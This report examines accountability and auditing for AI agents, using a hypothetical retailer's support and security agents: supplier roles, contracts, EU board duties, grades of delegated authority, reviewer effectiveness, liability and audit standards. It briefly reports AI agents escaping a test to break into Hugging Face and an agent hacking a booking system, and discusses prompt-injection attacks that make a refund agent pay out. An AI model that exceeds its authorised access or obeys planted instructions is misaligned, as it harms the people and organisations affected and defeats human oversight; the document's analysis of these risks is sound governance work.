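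CoSAI divides the failure into parts and gives each part an owner. The model provider answers for how susceptible the model is and for documenting its known weaknesses. The cloud company answers for isolating customers from one another. The application developer answers for input checks and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach and having an incident plan. The rule of one accountable party applies to each part, so four organisations may each have something to fix after a single leak.

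A company can also lose track of who is responsible without any dispute. Suppose the supplier releases a new model that follows planted instructions more readily than the last. Customer service assumes that the security team tested it, and the security team assumes that the supplier did. The supplier tested it with standard settings and assumes that customers test their own. Each assumption is reasonable, but nobody has tested the support agent as the retailer runs it. The fourth row of the responsibility table is meant to prevent this.

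For the most autonomous agents, CoSAI breaks its own rule and gives the agent platform's supplier and the application developer "shared accountability" for the agent's behaviour. A dispute would do the most damage with these systems. A customer can avoid this problem by dividing "behaviour" into smaller tasks, such as enforcing the refund limit or recording each tool call, and naming one party for each in the contract. CoSAI leaves penalties and compensation to law and contracts, so the table on its own gives the retailer no claim against anybody.

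Customers will usually complain to the company whose name is on the website. CoSAI cites a Canadian ruling that required an airline to pay a customer $812.02 after the airline's chatbot contradicted its policy on bereavement fares. The airline had to answer for what its chatbot said, though no attacker was involved and liability for what an AI does by itself is a larger question.

### Dividing the work between suppliers and customers

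The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix*, a catalogue of security controls for AI that can also serve as audit criteria, divides the supply chain into roles:

- A model provider develops, trains and distributes the model.
- An orchestrated service provider runs the platform that connects models to a company's data and tools.
- An application provider builds the finished product, such as a customer support agent.
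- An AI customer uses the product and has to control the risks within its own organisation.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) covers a fifth role, that of the company that supplies the computing infrastructure.

Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), an application provider is accountable for controls in its own infrastructure and in the products it offers. A company that sells a retailer a support agent therefore answers for the agent's refund limit if it doesn't work. If the retailer raises the limit from $200 to $2,000, the retailer answers for that choice.

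One company can hold several roles, and its roles can change when it changes products. If the retailer dropped its supplier and built a support agent on a rented platform, it would become an application provider as well as a customer. According to CoSAI, the developer of a finished application is responsible for the standing instructions that tell the model how to behave, but on a rented platform the customer is. In both cases the customer is responsible for the raw input, which for the retailer includes email from strangers. So even if the retailer buys a finished product, it is still responsible for deciding which messages reach the agent.

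The Cloud Security Alliance suggests that customers name separate owners for supplier risk, for regulatory compliance and for fitting the AI into the business. It also suggests keeping a register of AI suppliers with each one's risk rating, the state of its evidence and any open problems. At the retailer, the head of purchasing keeps the register and links each entry to the inventory. The retailer needs both lists because one supplier may provide several systems and one system may depend on several suppliers.

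### Contract terms that give the customer evidence

The retailer can rarely inspect a supplier's systems unless the contract allows it, and the retailer has the most bargaining power before signing. The Cloud Security Alliance calls for service agreements to include terms on logging, change management, incident communication and the right to audit. It also advises customers to demand an assurance report from the application provider before signing and regularly afterwards, and the right to audit both the report and the evidence behind it.

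The evidence should depend on what the supplier provides. CoSAI's minimum for a model provider includes red-team results and a model card, which describes the model's intended use and known limits. For a company that supplies an agent platform, the minimum includes documents on how the agent behaves and how people can override it, plus a SOC 2 Type II report. In that report, an outside auditor assesses whether the supplier's controls worked over a period, often several months to a year. The report can be good evidence of that, but it usually does not cover the permissions that the retailer gave its own agent.

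For services that support critical or important functions, Article 30 of DORA requires contracts to make suppliers report any development that might materially affect their ability to meet agreed service levels. But a new model could meet every target for speed and availability and still be easier to hijack. The retailer's contracts should therefore list the changes that require notice, such as a new model version, new standing instructions, an added tool or a weaker filter, and give the retailer time to test them before they take effect. This would be the most valuable clause in the security agent's contract, because its supplier now updates the model without asking.

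For the same critical services, Article 30 gives financial firms "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" over the supplier. It also lets the two sides agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect the rights of other clients. A supplier must help when an incident involves its service, free or at a price set in advance. A retailer outside DORA can ask for all of this but may not get it. A large model provider is unlikely to let every customer inspect its offices, so the retailer may get no more than a recent independent report and the right to question the auditor.

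The Cloud Security Alliance advises customers to examine an application provider's own credentials and how it vets its suppliers, rather than assess every supplier themselves. Customers should then check samples of evidence for the riskiest components. The Alliance also suggests rehearsing an incident that a supplier reports. A contract clause requiring suppliers to report incidents doesn't help if the warning goes to the inbox of an employee who has left.

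### What EU law requires of boards

Article 20 of the EU's second Network and Information Security Directive (NIS2) and Article 5 of DORA place duties on an organisation's management body, usually its board. Neither article mentions AI, but an AI agent is part of the technology they govern.

NIS2 applies to organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health, which it calls essential and important entities. Under Article 20 of the text published by the Council of the European Union, management bodies must approve the organisation's security measures and oversee their implementation, and can be held liable if the organisation breaks the rules on those measures. Their members must also take training to identify risks and assess how the organisation manages them. Article 21 sets out what the measures must include, such as supply chain security, access control and asset management.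 It does not prescribe an AI inventory, but keeping one is a sensible way to handle asset management for AI.

DORA is more detailed. Under Article 5, the management body bears "the ultimate responsibility" for technology risk. It must assign clear roles, set the firm's risk tolerance, provide a budget and approve audit plans. It must also set up reporting channels to keep it informed of contracts with technology suppliers, planned material changes and major incidents. All but the smallest financial firms need either a dedicated role that monitors those contracts or a senior manager who oversees the related risk. Under Article 28, a firm that uses outside suppliers remains fully responsible for its own legal obligations. The Florence School of Banking and Finance's *Digital operational resilience starts at the top* interprets the regulation as making resilience a matter of corporate governance,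 which a board cannot leave entirely to the IT department.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) interprets NIS2 as making members of management bodies personally accountable. Constantin (2026), in *The AI cybersecurity war has a new front line star*, contrasts this with the United States, where AI-related breaches have made the security chief a boardroom figure with seven-figure pay. Hiring an expensive security chief may help a European board, but under NIS2 the board itself keeps the duty to approve and oversee security measures, and the directive can lead to a ban on a chief executive.

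Minutes showing that the board approved an AI policy give an auditor little evidence of oversight. Better evidence would be a report to the board that ranks the AI systems by harm, followed by questions from directors and a decision that changed something. Similarly, a training certificate proves only that a director attended. A director who can explain why the security agent ranks above the support agent has probably understood the risk.

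The retailer may fall outside both DORA and NIS2. DORA would matter if it ran a regulated lending or payments business. NIS2 covers online marketplaces, so it could apply if the retailer let other sellers trade through its website. Because NIS2 is a directive, each member state has to write it into national law, and several are late. *Ireland faces EU financial sanctions over NIS2 delay* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the European Commission has referred Ireland, France, Spain and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice for not fully doing so. A company that operates in several countries therefore has to check the national law in each before its auditor can hold the board to Article 20.

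## Deciding which security decisions an AI may take and who answers for them

The retailer's inventory shows that its security agent can close any alert and disconnect any laptop or server. Management still has to decide which of these actions the agent may take without asking anyone, and a named person has to answer for each one.

### Four grades of authority

An organisation can give an AI system one of four grades of authority over an action:

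| Grade | How it works | Example at the retailer | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | The agent recommends an action, and a person decides and carries it out | Resetting a director's password | Analysts are too busy to read the advice |
| Act after approval | The agent prepares the action and carries it out once a person agrees | Disconnecting a payment server | Analysts approve without checking |
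| Act with a chance to cancel | The agent announces the action, waits for a set time and goes ahead unless someone objects | Suspending a supplier's login | Nobody sees the announcement |
| Act alone | The agent acts and reports afterwards | Disconnecting a laptop | Mistakes pile up before anyone reads the reports |

Each action needs its own grade, so a supplier's description of its whole product as "autonomous" or "human-supervised" is of little use to an auditor.

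A chance to cancel helps only if somebody is watching. If the agent announces a suspension at 3 a.m. and the next analyst arrives at 7, a ten-minute window only delays the suspension by ten minutes. An auditor should check how often people cancelled, and at what hours. As with override rates, a year without cancellations may only mean that nobody was checking.

When choosing a grade, management should first consider whether staff can undo the action. The help desk can reconnect a laptop in minutes, but nobody can recover unsaved files from a laptop the agent has wiped. The agent should need approval to wipe a laptop even during a fast-moving attack, because it can disconnect the laptop while a person decides.

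How many people an action affects also matters. Cutting off one laptop stops one employee from working, while cutting off the login server stops all 2,000. A fast-moving threat can justify giving the AI more authority. Ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment, may spread across a network before an analyst has read the alert. But when an employee copies the customer list a few pages at a time, the AI has plenty of time to ask an analyst.

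Lastly, management should consider the quality of the evidence. A file that exactly matches a known malicious program is strong evidence, while a login at an odd hour is weak evidence. The agent should never act alone based only on text that an outsider could have written, such as a username in a failed login.

These considerations can conflict. Ransomware on a payment server is a fast threat, but disconnecting the server stops sales. Some arithmetic helps here.

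### When acting alone pays

Suppose the retailer's network has become much busier and produces 10,000 alerts a day, 10 of them from real attacks. The agent flags 95% of the real ones and 1% of the rest. On an average day it flags 9.5 real attacks and 99.9 harmless alerts, so only 9.5 of its 109.4 flags, about 8.7%, are correct. Most flags are wrong despite the 1% error rate on harmless alerts because there are 999 harmless alerts for every real one.

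Let p be the share of flags that are right, C the cost of a false cut-off, and L the loss avoided by not waiting for a human. Acting at once saves L with probability p and wastes C with probability 1 − p. It pays when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + L)

| | Laptop | Server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false cut-off (C) | $100 | $50,000 |
| Loss avoided by not waiting (L) | $5,000 | $200,000 |
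| Threshold, C / (C + L) | 2% | 20% |
| Share of flags that are right (p) | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Average result of acting alone, per flag | Gain of $343 | Loss of about $28,300 |
| Decision | Act alone | Ask |

L is smaller than the total damage from an attack, because a human who answers quickly would prevent most of that damage anyway. At 8.7%, letting the AI act alone on a laptop is worthwhile if waiting for a human costs more than about $1,050. For a server, the threshold is about $526,000. Waiting costs more when nobody is on duty, so the right grade can change with the time of day.

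The retailer could also improve the agent. If it still caught 95% of attacks but flagged only 0.38% of harmless alerts, a fifth of its flags would be right and the server decision would roughly break even. Or the retailer could separate the strongest flags from the others. If a stricter rule caught only six of the 10 attacks but wrongly flagged one harmless alert in 10,000, about 86% of its flags would be right, so the agent could disconnect those servers alone and ask about the rest. Someone has to measure these shares on the retailer's own alerts, because a product that displays "90% confidence" may be right much less than 90% of the time.

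The case for letting the agent disconnect laptops on its own depends on two uncertain estimates: the number of attacks and the cost of a wrongful disconnection. If there are only two real attacks a day, the share of correct flags falls to just under 1.9%, and acting alone would cost more than it saves. The $100 estimate for a wrongful disconnection may also be too low. If every flag concerned a laptop, the agent would wrongly disconnect about 100 a day, so the average employee would lose a connection every 20 days. People would start demanding exemptions or working on their own devices, and the $100 does not include the cost of that.

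An attacker may also cause false cut-offs on purpose. The formula assumes false alarms are accidental, but someone who learns what triggers the agent can use it to shut down the retailer's machines. If an attacker causes 200 extra false flags in a day, the share of correct flags drops to 3.1%. That is still above the laptop threshold, so an agent following the formula disconnects about 309 laptops, 300 of them needlessly.

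Capping the number of laptops the agent may disconnect without approval limits the damage. If the cap is 12 an hour, eight hours of disconnections provoked by an attacker cost at most $9,600, just under the $10,000 that the retailer's board lets a system owner accept. An attacker might use up the cap before starting the real attack, so the system should alert an analyst as soon as the agent reaches it.

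Closing an alert is also an action that needs a grade, and managers easily forget to set one. The agent closes about 9,890 alerts a day, including, on average, one real attack every two days. People cannot read them all, and a random check of 100 a day would find a missed attack only about twice a year. The retailer should therefore also plant alerts with known answers and count how many the agent wrongly closes.

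### The written delegation

A delegation record is the document in which an organisation gives an AI system authority over an action. An auditor should find one for every action that the agent can take alone or with a chance to cancel. For laptops, the retailer's record might contain:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action and grade | Disconnect a staff laptop; act alone |
| Owner | The head of security operations, by name, with a named deputy |
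| Limits | 12 laptops an hour; no servers or tills |
| Evidence required | Readings from the laptop's security software, never text from a message or log alone |
| Reasons | The threshold calculation, test results on last quarter's alerts, and why approval would be too slow |
| Reversal | The help desk can reconnect a laptop; any duty manager can withdraw the agent's authority |
| Expiry | After six months, or as soon as the supplier changes the model |
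| Independent check | The risk manager |

The owner's recorded reasons let an auditor judge the decision to delegate by what the owner knew at the time. Without them, the auditor may judge it only by whether an accident followed. The reasons also show when the decision should be reviewed. If the owner let the AI act alone because they assumed 10 real attacks a day, and the number has since fallen to two, that justification no longer holds.

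The auditor should compare the record with the agent's live settings, then trace a sample of disconnections back to the evidence behind them. An agent that still acts under an expired record has no valid authority, even if every disconnection was correct. The retailer can avoid this by having the software enforce the expiry date, so that if someone forgets to renew the record, the agent goes back to asking for approval.

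### What a human reviewer adds

Many organisations consider accountability settled once a person approves the AI's decisions. The threshold formula also depends on that person deciding correctly after taking time to look. If analysts approve everything, their review delays the retailer's response without preventing any false cut-offs.

At ten minutes each, 109 flags take 18 hours to review, which is more than two analysts can do in one shift. Analysts also learn bad habits from this work, because one who rejects every flag is right 91% of the time.

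Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 and interviewed 21 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch networks for attacks. Analysts said that many alarms correctly detected behaviour that was legitimate in their organisation, and the researchers warn that constantly checking such alarms can desensitise people. The study is small and records what analysts perceive, so it does not measure how many attacks they miss.

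Medicine has better measurements of over-reliance. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed experiments with software that advises clinicians and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. The effect may differ in size among security analysts, but they also work under time pressure with software that is often right.

In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono and Xu (2024) found that working security teams that adopted a generative AI tool resolved incidents about 30% faster, but they could not rule out other causes. Analysts who had stopped checking the tool's answers would also work faster, so the speedup is not evidence of careful review.

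Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly asked for help understanding technical data or improving their writing, and kept the important judgements for themselves. This is reassuring about the lowest grade of authority, where the AI only advises. It is weaker evidence about an analyst with 109 proposed actions to approve, because that analyst did not choose to consult the AI.

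The retailer can test whether its analysts filter out enough harmless flags. Before review, harmless flags outnumber real ones by 10.5 to one. If disconnecting a server after review still saves $200,000 when the attack is real, approvals save money overall only when harmless flags outnumber real ones by less than four to one among those approved. Analysts therefore have to approve real flags at least 2.6 times as often as harmless ones. An auditor can measure this by planting 50 flags of each kind. An analyst who approves 45 real and nine harmless flags has a ratio of five and is a useful control. An analyst who approves 48 real and 40 harmless flags has a ratio of only 1.2 and mostly delays the response.

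Even a good reviewer can block an action only if the software stops when told to, and in workflow tests by Deng and colleagues, some software did not. Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. An analyst with ten seconds per approval is in that position, so the owner who set the workload should answer for the result.

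### Liability when an AI acts on its own

If the security agent harms an outsider, the law decides which person or company has to pay, and the law on this is unsettled.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September. LASST wants the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation, and seeks no damages. Hugging Face is not a party to the suit. Its head had said it would not take legal action for the time being, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026). LASST therefore bases its right to sue on the staff time and money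 it diverted to deal with the hack. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes such access. Proving that a person knew is difficult. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST accuses employees or officers of causing the break-in with actual knowledge or wilful blindness. LASST points to choices that people at OpenAI allegedly made before the agents acted, including turning off cyber guardrails and setting the agents tasks they could not solve as intended.

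The suit also relies on section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue in defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The rule therefore covers both providers and deployers. OpenAI is both in the LASST case, according to the complaint as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

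The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It removes one defence but does not make anyone automatically liable. A defendant can still offer evidence that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that another party was partly at fault. LASST would still have to prove what people at OpenAI knew.

The legislature clarified in September 2025 which defences and evidence remain available, after business groups feared that courts would refuse to hear any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Courts might well have rejected the forbidden defence even without the rule. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had used it successfully. In the bereavement-fare case, the tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, which had called its chatbot a "separate legal entity".

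For a retailer with customers in California, the rule makes the delegation record important evidence. The record can show that the owner took care by setting limits, running tests and providing a means of reversal, but it can also show that the owner foresaw the harm that occurred. If managers wrote less down to avoid that risk, they would have little to prove that they had taken care.

Federal hacking law is harder to apply. In Johnson (2026), *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, says he would not bring a charge under the present Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at the AI companies told an agent to break in. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, replies that this excuse gets weaker with each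 incident, because a company that has seen several can hardly claim not to know what its agents can do. The same reasoning would count against a retailer that kept ignoring its own agent's mistakes.

Amazon sued Perplexity, which provides an AI shopping assistant that customers used on Amazon's website. In the appeals court's ruling, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote that the assistant was a tool and that the customer using it, not Perplexity, had probably "accessed" Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the customer's computer and sent back instructions, but never contacted Amazon's servers directly. The court applied the same reasoning to the federal and Californian hacking laws and lifted an order against Perplexity.

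The court's narrow opinion left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and whether a provider with more control over its agent would count as the one gaining access. The opinion may not help OpenAI much, because OpenAI was running the Hugging Face agents itself and had no separate customer. But if the retailer's security agent probed a stranger's server, the retailer would be the user.

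Regulators can act without settling these questions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can investigate business practices that may be unfair or deceptive. CBS News reports in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that an FTC spokesperson confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026. Curi (2026) writes in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that each subpoena is 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

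These are inquiries, and the FTC has not announced any finding against either company. But its request for marketing materials is a useful warning to deployers, such as a retailer that advertises "a person checks every decision," to make sure such claims are true.

Anthropic warned investors in the filing for its share offering that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, Curi reports. It has also said that the FTC's investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. If a model were redesigned, customers who relied on tests of the old version might no longer be justified in delegating security decisions to it.

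### Who should pay

The argument for holding the deployer responsible is that the deployer decides what the agent can do. The retailer chose to connect its security agent to the payment servers and could have required approval. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, says a company using a security testing tool built on someone else's model is "fully liable" if the tool goes wrong. He adds that suing the supplier rarely works, because the disclaimers in its contract usually hold. ConductAtlas, a service that analyses terms of service, interprets Anthropic's consumer terms as making users fully responsible for what an agent does on their behalf.

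A deployer cannot inspect or retrain the model, and a user may know even less about it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Making that user pay would do little to prevent similar cases, since few people would expect such a request to lead to hacking. The provider is much better placed to test for this behaviour and correct it for all its customers at once.

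The law professor Gabriel Weil wants developers of the most advanced AI to face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they took reasonable care. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares them to people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger, who are already strictly liable. Under such a rule, a provider could not avoid liability by showing that it had done the usual tests, so it would have a reason to invent better ones. A later article, *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026), calls for three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct.

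Ryan Calo, another law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence, for example in testing or monitoring, and the standards for reasonable care are still forming. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security. A victim may not need to explain the model's inner workings. Anat Lior, also a law professor, compares such a case to one in which a self-driving car runs a red light and a court can infer fault from the event itself.

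Lior would often place the main responsibility on the leading AI developers, and a share on companies that host or deploy a model when their choices contribute to the harm. Dividing responsibility by what each party controlled seems the fairest of these approaches, and it gives each party a reason to take care. California's rule allows for this division because it admits evidence of other parties' fault. However, the victim may have to wait while the companies dispute their shares.

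Even when fault is divided fairly, the deployer may bear most of the loss. Suppose a retailer lets its AI security agent disconnect servers without human approval, and the supplier changes the model without notice. The new version takes the payment servers offline for four hours, and the retailer loses $200,000 in sales. A court might blame each company equally, but if the contract caps the supplier's liability at $40,000, the retailer bears the other $160,000. The retailer should base the agent's authority on the loss it would bear under its contracts.

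## Choosing the standard to audit against

Before an outside auditor can examine either of the retailer's agents, the auditor and the retailer have to agree on the criteria and the scope, meaning the components, actions and dates that the audit covers. Whoever pays for the audit usually has a lot of influence over both, and can use it to get a favourable report that covers very little.

### How a narrow scope produces an empty report

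Suppose the support agent's supplier hires an auditor to examine the language model but not the refund tool. Testers send the model 1,000 hostile emails asking for money, and it agrees to pay in 10 cases. The supplier can truthfully advertise that its model resisted 99% of attacks in an independent audit.

The retailer learns very little from this. If criminals send 10,000 similar emails in one night and the agent complies at the same rate, it agrees to 100 refunds. They could cost $19,000, or at most $5,000 if the payment software caps the agent's daily total. Nobody checked the cap because it belongs to the refund tool. Nobody checked whether the agent can split a large claim into small ones either, or whether the approval screen's "Reject" button works.

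The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies AI agents and arranges insurance for them, told the Financial Stability Board in its *Response to Consultation* that assessing the model alone cannot establish whether a deployment is under proper control. AIUC has a commercial interest in this view because it sells assessments of whole agents, but tests by Deng and colleagues, in which some workflows ignored a reviewer's rejection, support it.

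A scope can also be too narrow in time or place. An audit of the support agent in a quiet February misses the January rush of returns, when clerks approve refunds in a hurry. Testers who use a copy of the system with a mock payment service learn nothing about the real service's settings.

The retailer can avoid these gaps by starting from the claim it wants to rely on, such as "hostile emails cannot cost us more than $5,000 in a day". It then puts in scope everything whose failure could make the claim false, including the payment software, any other tool that can give customers money or store credit, the credentials that could bypass the cap and the people who can raise it. The program that checks the spelling of the agent's replies can stay out of scope. The audit report should list the exclusions near the front, with a reason for each.

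The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) requires audit criteria to be relevant, objective, measurable and complete. The criterion "The agent has appropriate safeguards" is not measurable. "An authorised person approves every refund above $200 before payment" is measurable but incomplete, because an agent can avoid the approval by splitting a large refund into payments of $200 or less. Adding "counting all refunds on one order together" makes the criterion cover split refunds.

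The two sides should also agree in advance which changes would make the result out of date. AIUC's list includes higher approval thresholds, so raising the support agent's $200 limit would require another review. AIUC generally prefers to retest only what the change affects, if someone can show the rest is unaffected.

### The main options

An organisation doesn't have to write all its criteria itself. It can choose from several published standards and schemes, which differ greatly in what an auditor examines:

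| Option | What it covers | Who oversees the auditor | How long the result lasts | Attacks during testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | National accreditation bodies | Three years, with annual checks | Not required |
| SOC 2 | The controls of a service | The accountancy profession and its licensing boards | Covers a past date or period; customers usually want a new report each year | Not required |
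| AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI | Controls for each company in the AI supply chain | Nobody for a self-assessment; otherwise it depends on the certificate | Depends on the certificate | Depends on the certificate |
| NIST's SP 800-53 overlays for AI | Security controls adapted to AI | No certification scheme | No set period | Depends on the controls chosen |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security of an AI system from design to retirement | ETSI accredits nobody | No set period | Security testing before release |
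| AIUC-1 | A particular AI agent | AIUC | Twelve months, with quarterly tests | Yes |

### ISO/IEC 42001: the management system

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews it uses to manage its AI. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation can leave some out if it justifies each omission. The organisation also decides which parts of its business the certificate covers.

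According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the auditor first reviews the management system's documents and design, then returns to check how well it works in practice. The certification body that employs the auditor is itself audited. BSI, for example, holds accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from American, Dutch and British bodies. This outside supervision is the scheme's main advantage.

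But the standard doesn't require anyone to test an agent by attacking it. The retailer could identify prompt injection as a risk, name an owner, formally accept the risk and review the decision every year. An auditor might reasonably find that the management system works, even if an attacker could use prompt injection to make the support agent pay 100 refunds.

### SOC 2: the accountant's report

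A SOC 2 report contains a licensed accountant's opinion on a service provider's controls. The 61 criteria date from 2017 and fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only the 33 security criteria are compulsory. A Type I report covers only the design of the controls on one date, so it is weaker evidence than a Type II report.

Reports vary a good deal in quality. The audited company chooses and pays its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. The security executive Lenny Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC reports.

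A customer can often recognise a superficial audit, because a Type II report lists each control with the auditor's test and the result. Suppose one of the supplier's controls requires an engineer to review every change to the support agent's prompt. In one report, the auditor "asked the head of engineering" and found no exceptions. In another, the auditor checked 25 of the year's 310 changes and found two without a review. The second report is better evidence, even though it lists exceptions.

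The retailer should also check the report for two gaps. A supplier can leave its own suppliers out of the auditor's testing, so a report on the support agent may not cover the company that provides the model. The report also usually lists controls that customers must operate for the supplier's controls to work, such as removing the accounts of staff who leave. If the retailer never reads that list, the auditor's opinion may not hold for its use of the service.

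The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the October draft adds "points of focus" on prompt manipulation, data poisoning (tampering with training data), model monitoring and AI governance. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the draft, it will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although auditors may adopt it sooner. A customer who waits for a report covering all of 2028 may not get it until early 2029.

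Even then, the new points may not lead to much testing. Under current rules, points of focus help an auditor interpret a criterion, but the auditor does not have to assess each one. Unless that changes, a supplier could receive a favourable SOC 2 report without anyone trying to manipulate its prompts.

A separate proposal may do more to clarify vague scopes. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) covers proposed changes to the rules for how a company describes its system in the report. The retailer needs that description to tell whether the audit covered the refund tool.

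### Control catalogues without a pass mark

The AI Controls Matrix is the most useful option for dividing the work between suppliers and customers. The Cloud Security Alliance published the first version in July 2025, with 243 control objectives in 18 domains, and has since released version 1.1. Many of the objectives concern paperwork. For example, the first control under audit and assurance is to establish, document and maintain policies on auditing, and to review them at least once a year. An organisation could do this well and still give its AI system a refund tool with no limit.

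STAR for AI is the Alliance's scheme for publishing the results in a public registry of suppliers. An entry may be based only on the supplier's answers to a questionnaire. The registry also accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and in June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that suppliers could add a mark for AIUC-1. A buyer should therefore check what evidence supports an entry, especially if it has the AIUC-1 mark. That mark appears on a company's listing, but the certificate covers only the agent that the company submitted.

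NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of more than 1,000 security and privacy controls and enhancements, used mainly by US government agencies and their contractors. An overlay selects the controls that suit one kind of system and adapts them. At the time of its January 2026 workshop, NIST was still developing overlays for several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. The retailer can borrow from the drafts, but it can't earn a certificate.

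ETSI, a European standards body, announced EN 304 223 in January 2026. Its 13 principles cover an AI system's design, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. Many of its provisions are requirements, which are easier to audit than general advice. It also divides duties between developers and operators, so the retailer could audit both of its agents against the operators' duties. A supplier that claims to comply may have assessed itself, so the retailer should ask who did the assessment.

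### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a standard for AI agents. According to Zeltser, it has more than 50 controls in six domains: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2, it requires someone to attack the agent.

An audit starts with a choice of scope. Sensiba, an accounting firm that offers AIUC-1 audits, begins by defining the product or agent and reviewing its architecture. Schellman (2026), which became the first accredited auditor in February, collects audit evidence and writes a detailed report, while AIUC does the technical testing and issues the certificate.

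AIUC's response to the Financial Stability Board includes an example that closely matches the retailer's support agent. The risk is that an agent makes an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. The evidence would include:

- the settings that restrict which tools the agent can use
- limits on the rate or value of transactions
- records of the agent's tool calls
- an independent test that attempts unauthorised actions, access to restricted data and decisions outside the agent's purpose.

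In the example, human approval of sensitive actions is only an optional, supplemental control. A certified refund agent might therefore issue refunds without human approval. That could be reasonable if the other limits are tight, but a retailer would be wrong to assume that certification means a person checks the large refunds.

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts twelve months, and the agent must undergo technical tests every quarter, which is clearly better than an annual audit visit. However, if the supplier tests in January and April and replaces the model in February, customers may use an untested agent for two months. The standard also changes every quarter. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, reports that the January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added controls for voice agents. Two certificates from the same year may therefore rest on different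 criteria, so a buyer should ask which version applied.

Mindgard says the library has more than 5,000 test scenarios, but many are variations on the same kind of attack, and an agent may face only some of the scenarios. KPMG (2026) announced in August that its aIQ Capture platform had gained the certificate after more than 900 technical tests. These covered prompt injection, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), content safety and other problems. The announcement doesn't include how many tests were in each category or how many the platform failed. The certificate covers only aIQ Capture, so a client who uses a different KPMG agent can't rely on it.

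The split of tests between categories matters. A common rule of thumb is that if an agent passes all n independent tests, its true failure rate is probably below 3/n. For 900 prompt injection tests, that limit is about 0.33%. At that rate, the retailer would pay 33 refunds, worth $6,270, in response to 10,000 hostile emails. If only 200 of the tests had involved prompt injection, the limit would be 1.5%, or 150 refunds worth $28,500. These figures assume that real attackers would do no better than the testers.

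According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, an organisation that already has AI governance in place may gain the certificate in five to ten weeks. That is fast enough to help a start-up whose customer is in a hurry. But ten weeks of observation can't show that a control worked all year, so the auditor would have to rely on older records, and the retailer should ask how far back those records go.

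Mindgard reports that AIUC has not published what happens when a certified agent fails a quarterly test. The retailer's contract should therefore require the supplier to disclose a failure within a few days and share the result of the retest.

### Who checks the certifier

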